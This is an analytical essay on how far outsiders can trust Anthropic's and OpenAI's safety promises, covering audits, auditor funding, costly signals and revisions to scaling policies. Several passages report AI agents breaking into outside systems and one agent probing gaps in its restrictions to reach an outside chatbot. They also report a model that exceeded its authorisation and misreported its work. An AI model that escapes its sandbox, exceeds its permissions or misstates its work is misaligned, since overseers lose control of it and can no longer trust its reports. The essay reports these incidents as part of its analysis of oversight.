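Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence readers should have in an audit, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. They consider the first level the best of current practice. At that level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. They take still less on trust at the third and fourth levels, and at the fourth they can rule out significant deception by the company.

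The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and, soon, the second for the most advanced developers. The higher two levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible. METR's October review relied on a single company document, so it seems to belong near the bottom of this scale. The METR team now working inside Anthropic could plausibly reach the second level if it is allowed to examine the whole company.

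For the biological weapons filters, an auditor at the first level might test Anthropic's public product, then find and report that the filters worked. An auditor at the second level would be more likely to discover that another group of users had no filters. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming results the company selected. An audit should state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise a company could keep citing an audit of a system it had since replaced.

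The access the paper proposes could help auditors judge whether a company would have behaved well without its promise, though no level of assurance can show this directly. This access includes decision records, the allocation of computing power and staff interviews. If an auditor found a launch schedule from before the promise and a slower one from afterwards, with a memo explaining the delay, that would be better evidence than any public score.

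Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test models or products, including METR and UL Solutions, and such organisations could gain work or influence if audits became standard. The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim in it. These organisations' interest in audits is a reason to look closely at who would check the auditors. The paper proposes that a public body do this, similar to the one that oversees the accountants of listed American companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

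### Choosing and paying the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and both have sought significant control over what reviewers may publish, according to a Reuters report summarised in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks and now plans three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known evaluator |
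|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which studies biological risks |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge this | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and about as much access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions about risks, incidents and practices. They aren't allowed to see customer data, the design of the models or anything covered by legal privilege. If Anthropic's lawyers commissioned a study of a safety failure, METR might be unable to read it because of privilege, although nobody has reported that Anthropic has used privilege this way.

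Gyges (2026) answers the question in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, mainly on the grounds that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges gives the least weight to Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's access. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and don't need the bank's permission to stay.

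The argument about money is less convincing. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani report. Gyges points out that this access is worth a lot. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through another organisation, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, and suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

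METR's publications suggest that it is independent of the companies it evaluates. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and October. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR suggested that the company's models had plausibly passed a warning threshold. But none of these findings required Anthropic to cancel a product. Concluding that a finished model is too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

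Illinois will forbid developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that depends on fees can still lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Suppose an annual audit brings in $2 million of profit, and a harsh report raises the chance that the client will leave from 10 to 60 percent. The report then costs the auditor an expected $1 million in the following year alone.

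Pollution audits provide good evidence that an auditor's independence from the company matters. In 2013 the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

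Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they would make auditors disclose their financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors.

A government could copy the Gujarat arrangement by charging every frontier developer a levy and assigning the auditors itself. This would work best for things a second auditor can recheck, such as whether a filter is running. Nobody yet has the equivalent of a pollution meter for misalignment, and few organisations have the expertise to look for it. If only two or three can do the job, a randomly assigned auditor won't be very different from the one the developer would have chosen.

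## What companies did when safety was costly

The best evidence of how much money executives would give up for safety comes from occasions when they had to choose between the two. An auditor can check whether a filter is running but can't measure what executives would sacrifice.

A costly signal is an act that a company without the claimed motive would be unlikely to take, because of what it would have to give up. Statements require less sacrifice. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, and that both released flagship models and filed to sell shares in the same fortnight. The papers may have been sincere, but a company with no intention of slowing down could have published them too.

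### How much a costly act proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why cost matters. Suppose half of all developers are committed to safety, and one developer delays a model after a worrying test. If 80 percent of committed companies would have done this but only 20 percent of uncommitted ones, the probability that this company is committed is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

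If 50 of 100 companies are committed to safety, and 40 of those and 10 of the uncommitted ones would delay a model, then 40 of the 50 companies that delay are committed. But perhaps the model also had bugs that customers would have hated, and 70 percent of uncommitted companies would have delayed it anyway. Then 35 uncommitted companies would delay along with the 40 committed ones, and seeing a company delay would raise the probability that it is committed only from 50 to 53 percent. A delay of the same length is therefore much weaker evidence of motive in the second case.

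Launching anyway is also evidence about a company's commitment. With the first set of numbers, 10 committed and 40 uncommitted companies would launch, so the probability that a company that launches is committed falls to 20 percent.

The company also has to give up something it could otherwise have had. OpenAI gave up very little when Sam Altman said on 12 September 2026 that it would not sell shares to the public that year. He said that with everything happening in safety, it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", but OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, as Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* notes.

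Nobody knows the true percentages for any AI company, so the formula can't produce a score. It can still help identify what to ask about each case: what the company promised, what it stood to lose by keeping the promise, what it did, and what else could explain its actions.

### Anthropic's delay and its stricter safeguards

In mid-February 2025, Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Dario Amodei learned on Slack that senior safety staff were worried that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create biological weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). Five members of the Frontier Red Team were at a conference in Santa Clara when they got the results of a controlled trial. They studied the results for hours but still couldn't decide whether the model was safe. Anthropic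 held the release for ten days. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room* takes this account from an investigation by TIME magazine.

Anthropic had promised, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) puts it, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Keeping the promise cost the company ten days of Claude 3.7 Sonnet sales while it was trying to keep up with competitors. The next generation of Claude came out in May, so ten days was roughly a tenth of the time 3.7 Sonnet could have been the company's newest model.

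A purely commercial company might have waited too, because its own experts had just warned that the product might help someone build a weapon, and a plaintiff's lawyer could have used that message in court after an attack. Anthropic then released the model without the stricter protections it gave Claude Opus 4 in May. The delay is decent evidence that testers could hold up a launch at Anthropic, but it doesn't show what the company would have done if the fix had taken six months.

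Claude Opus 4 was a harder test of the policy. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME article, that the model was more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic added the stricter protections before launch even though it wasn't sure the model needed them.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic later wrote that it had managed this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and that some other companies had since installed similar filters against biological weapons. Both facts make the filters weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety, because companies that talk less about their own commitment evidently found them worth having. But Anthropic acted before it could point to rivals doing the same.

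Anthropic also made its own rules easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it changed the security standard for models like it so that the weights no longer had to be protected against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible, but Anthropic reached this conclusion just before it would have had to meet the standard. In 2026 it disclosed that the filters had not covered its contractors' traffic for eleven months.

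### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic did not allow its customers to use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax these policies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. If Anthropic refused, it could lose its Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon could also label it a "supply chain risk", which could restrict its role in defence programmes, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. There was also talk of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence.

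Anthropic refused, and the department cut its use of Claude and applied the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. This account comes from Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relies partly on Axios.

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annualized sales in October 2025. The company had also raised $30 billion earlier that February. The label was probably the bigger threat, since it could worry any customer that also sold to the military. Anthropic had to choose before a court had considered whether the label was lawful.

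Anthropic's refusal to change its terms for the Pentagon is the best evidence of restraint among the cases here. Accepting would have been easy, since it required nothing else, and City AM reports that rivals had signed broader agreements with the Pentagon, which suggests many companies in Anthropic's position would have accepted. The refusal may have pleased customers and helped Anthropic hire engineers who dislike military work, and its sales grew enormously in the following months. But in February the company couldn't have been confident that the publicity would be worth more than the government's goodwill.

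However, the refusal concerned two uses of Claude that Anthropic objected to, and it is much weaker evidence about whether the company would stop developing a model that might cause a catastrophe. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published a new scaling policy that dropped its general promise to stop in such cases. The Bayes example treats commitment to safety as something a company either has or lacks, but a company can be stubborn about one principle and flexible about another.

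### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training through rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company did this because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of that framework required safeguards during the development of such a model, so OpenAI was partly keeping an earlier promise.

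OpenAI wrote that the pause came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. The company also began monitoring far more of its training, which it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI was paying for this itself instead of charging customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

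But OpenAI had strong reasons to pause even if it cared only about money. Its agents had just attacked another company, and a second attack in the same month would have been a disaster in court and in the press. Perhaps 70 percent of uncommitted companies would have done the same, as in the weaker version of the Bayes example.

A smaller incident followed on 20 September, when OpenAI gave an agent a search task that it was supposed to do without the internet. When its searches failed, the agent looked for gaps in the restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. It tried a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It restarted training on 1 October, so the pause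 lasted eleven days at most.

The September pause is probably better evidence of restraint than the August one. An agent had asked a chatbot for help, which did little visible harm, and OpenAI could have closed the gap and continued. Instead it stopped much more than the run that had gone wrong and publicly explained why. But a company under that much scrutiny may have feared a leak, so even this pause doesn't prove that its attitude had changed.

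The same incident tested the new procedures OpenAI had promised in August. Staff were to pause an activity immediately if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. In September the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the agent by hand two and a half hours after they got the alert, about two hours past OpenAI's own deadline.

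When OpenAI resumed training, it kept its most capable models off the internet and gave them stored copies of web pages. It had set other agents to look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had earlier questioned whether such a step was worth the burden for a company acting alone, since it might mean moving research teams into data centres in places like Iowa. It also reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. So OpenAI wasn't acting entirely alone. OpenAI plans to restore access once better safeguards "justify" it, but it hasn't described those safeguards, according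 to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

OpenAI paused training but kept selling its models. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions that the company added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the September incident. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the August effort looked genuine but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted.

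Anthropic did not announce a similar pause in August. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic made this argument even though it had disclosed three weeks earlier that its own models had got into three organisations' systems.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but didn't quite meet the standard for "staying within scope and authorization" or for telling users what work it had done, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

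OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers would dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. It had released GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier and had more models on the way, so the loss was easier to bear. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* still calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. If most companies launch in such cases, the decision is fairly good evidence of restraint, but outsiders don't know how many models companies shelve quietly.

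### OpenAI's record in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's earlier record was worse. It promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise attracted researchers and good publicity in 2023, but keeping it would mostly have meant giving up chips later, when OpenAI could have used them to run a very popular chatbot. It was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power as of 2023. If that power grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2 percent. OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its computing power, so outsiders couldn't check whether it kept the promise. A chip shortage might explain some of the refusals,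 but OpenAI was supposed to keep its promise even when chips were short.

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 6 percent of the computing power used for its AI research had gone to safety work during a sample week in July. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. The 6 percent isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by a certain date. Still, Anthropic published its figure even though it isn't flattering for a company known for safety.

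The other well-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, one day before Google's developer conference. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had only nine days to test it. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test models before release, and it did test this one, so it kept its promise in a narrow sense. Nine days might be enough for a model only a little more capable than the last one. But when executives set a launch date to beat a rival, testers who need three more weeks have to ask for a delay when executives have a strong reason to refuse.

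OpenAI has changed many of its managers and procedures since both cases, so its conduct in September 2026 is a better guide to how it behaves today.

### How the safety frameworks changed

A company can also avoid the sacrifices a promise would require by rewriting it first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their frameworks repeatedly. The table lists the most relevant changes.

| Date | Framework | Tighter | Looser | Company's reason for loosening |
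|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Full tests after six months of improvements instead of three | Frequent tests left less time for better ones |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities don't come in neat levels |
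| April 2025 | OpenAI | | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk; safeguards may change if a rival has weaker ones | A rival's release could change the overall risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | | No required protection against sophisticated insiders | Misuse by many users is the main danger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular risk reports and public goals | No general promise to stop | One company pausing alone may make the world less safe |
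| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Must disclose that it has redacted a risk report | At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, instead of all regular-clearance staff | The company is growing and some details are very sensitive |

OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The company promised not to do this lightly and to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was happy overall with the updated framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, thought OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its rules on how people use its models.

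Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a bigger change. Under earlier versions, the company was supposed to stop if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough, unless it first revised the policy. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". City AM and The Indian Express reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released a similar one.

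Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains promises for three situations, mostly concerning "highly capable" models. These are models that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

If Anthropic has a model that could pose a catastrophic risk and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt too, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

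Anthropic's three promises don't commit it to delaying in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, though since April it has added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations they don't cover. Unfortunately, a firm promise would be most useful in that kind of race, which is probably also the most likely kind.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. It had also found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. It added that no company could provide some of the safeguards it might need later on its own, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by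 one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, wrote that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but thinks it still broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder to trust or coordinate with the company. Both can be right, because the fine print allowed the policy to change, but many people took the earlier versions as a promise to stop, and Anthropic benefited from that impression.

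A company committed to safety would have changed the policy if it believed Kaplan's argument, and so would an uncommitted one, so the revision is weak evidence about motive. It is much stronger evidence about how far a voluntary policy can bind a company. Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have required large sacrifices, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept it. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but doesn't claim that one caused the other. AI and American politics also changed a great deal in between.

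Kaplan's argument depends on how much a pause would harm a developer. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in two months and still released leading models afterwards, so a developer can evidently survive a two-week pause. Anthropic was worried about a pause that might last until someone invented a new kind of security, and OpenAI's experience doesn't show that a company could survive that.

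Version 3.0 also gave outsiders more to check. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and METR's criticisms in October and November would have been harder to make without one. Anthropic also sets itself public goals that it calls nonbinding. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished on 6 October 2026. So at least one nonbinding goal led to real work, although Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met.

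In November, around the time of its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Under earlier versions of the policy, passing a threshold without the right safeguards was supposed to halt a model's development. Now, passing one can lead to better security, closer monitoring and outside review while development continues.

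OpenAI has moved the other way in practice, though not yet clearly in its written policy. In August it told Axios that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. Since then it has required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and introduced safety cases, written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next stage. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow down its releases. The rewritten framework will matter because the company's legal duties are narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and European law, applies to models it has released but only in some cases to models it uses internally, and the agents that broke out in July and September were all inside the company.

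### Warnings that outsiders never hear about

Outsiders know about most of these cases because a company announced them or someone leaked them. A company has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety. If its executives overrule a tester and nothing goes wrong, the public will probably never hear of it. The public record therefore makes companies look more careful than they are.

Selective disclosure also makes careful and careless companies harder to tell apart. Suppose each gets 30 serious internal warnings, and the careful company heeds 24 of them while the careless one heeds 12. Both announce three-quarters of the resulting delays, and one in six of the overruled warnings leaks. The public then learns of 18 heeded warnings and one overruled warning at the careful company, and nine heeded and three overruled at the careless one. Judged by those cases, the careful company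 heeds about 95% of its warnings and the careless one 75%, when the true rates are 80% and 40%.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings heeded | 24 of 30 (80%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Delays the public hears about | 18 | 9 |
| Overruled warnings the public hears about | 1 | 3 |
| Apparent share heeded | 95% | 75% |

The careful company is really twice as likely to heed a warning, but to the public it looks only about a quarter more likely.

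Leaks also depend on how happy the staff are. Much of what the public knows about the Superalignment team and GPT-4o came from people who had fallen out with OpenAI or were worried about it. Anthropic has had fewer such public disputes. This may be because it overrules fewer warnings, or because its employees trust the company more and talk to reporters less. The story of the ten-day delay in 2025 made Anthropic look good. If the company had launched on schedule, TIME would probably never have written about the hotel room in Santa Clara.

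Companies also don't disclose some of their restraint. They may decide not to train a model at all, or keep a delay secret so that rivals don't learn how far along they are. They can publish these decisions later if they want the credit, but they seldom volunteer the warnings they ignored.

Anthropic already collects part of the missing information. Under its current policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the board gets an update on the reports every quarter. The company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. Publishing a yearly count of the safety warnings staff raised before launches, and of how many executives overruled, would reveal few secrets about the models. METR's team inside Anthropic could check the count against internal messages. A company that published a bad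 count would also show some commitment to openness, since doing so could hurt its reputation.
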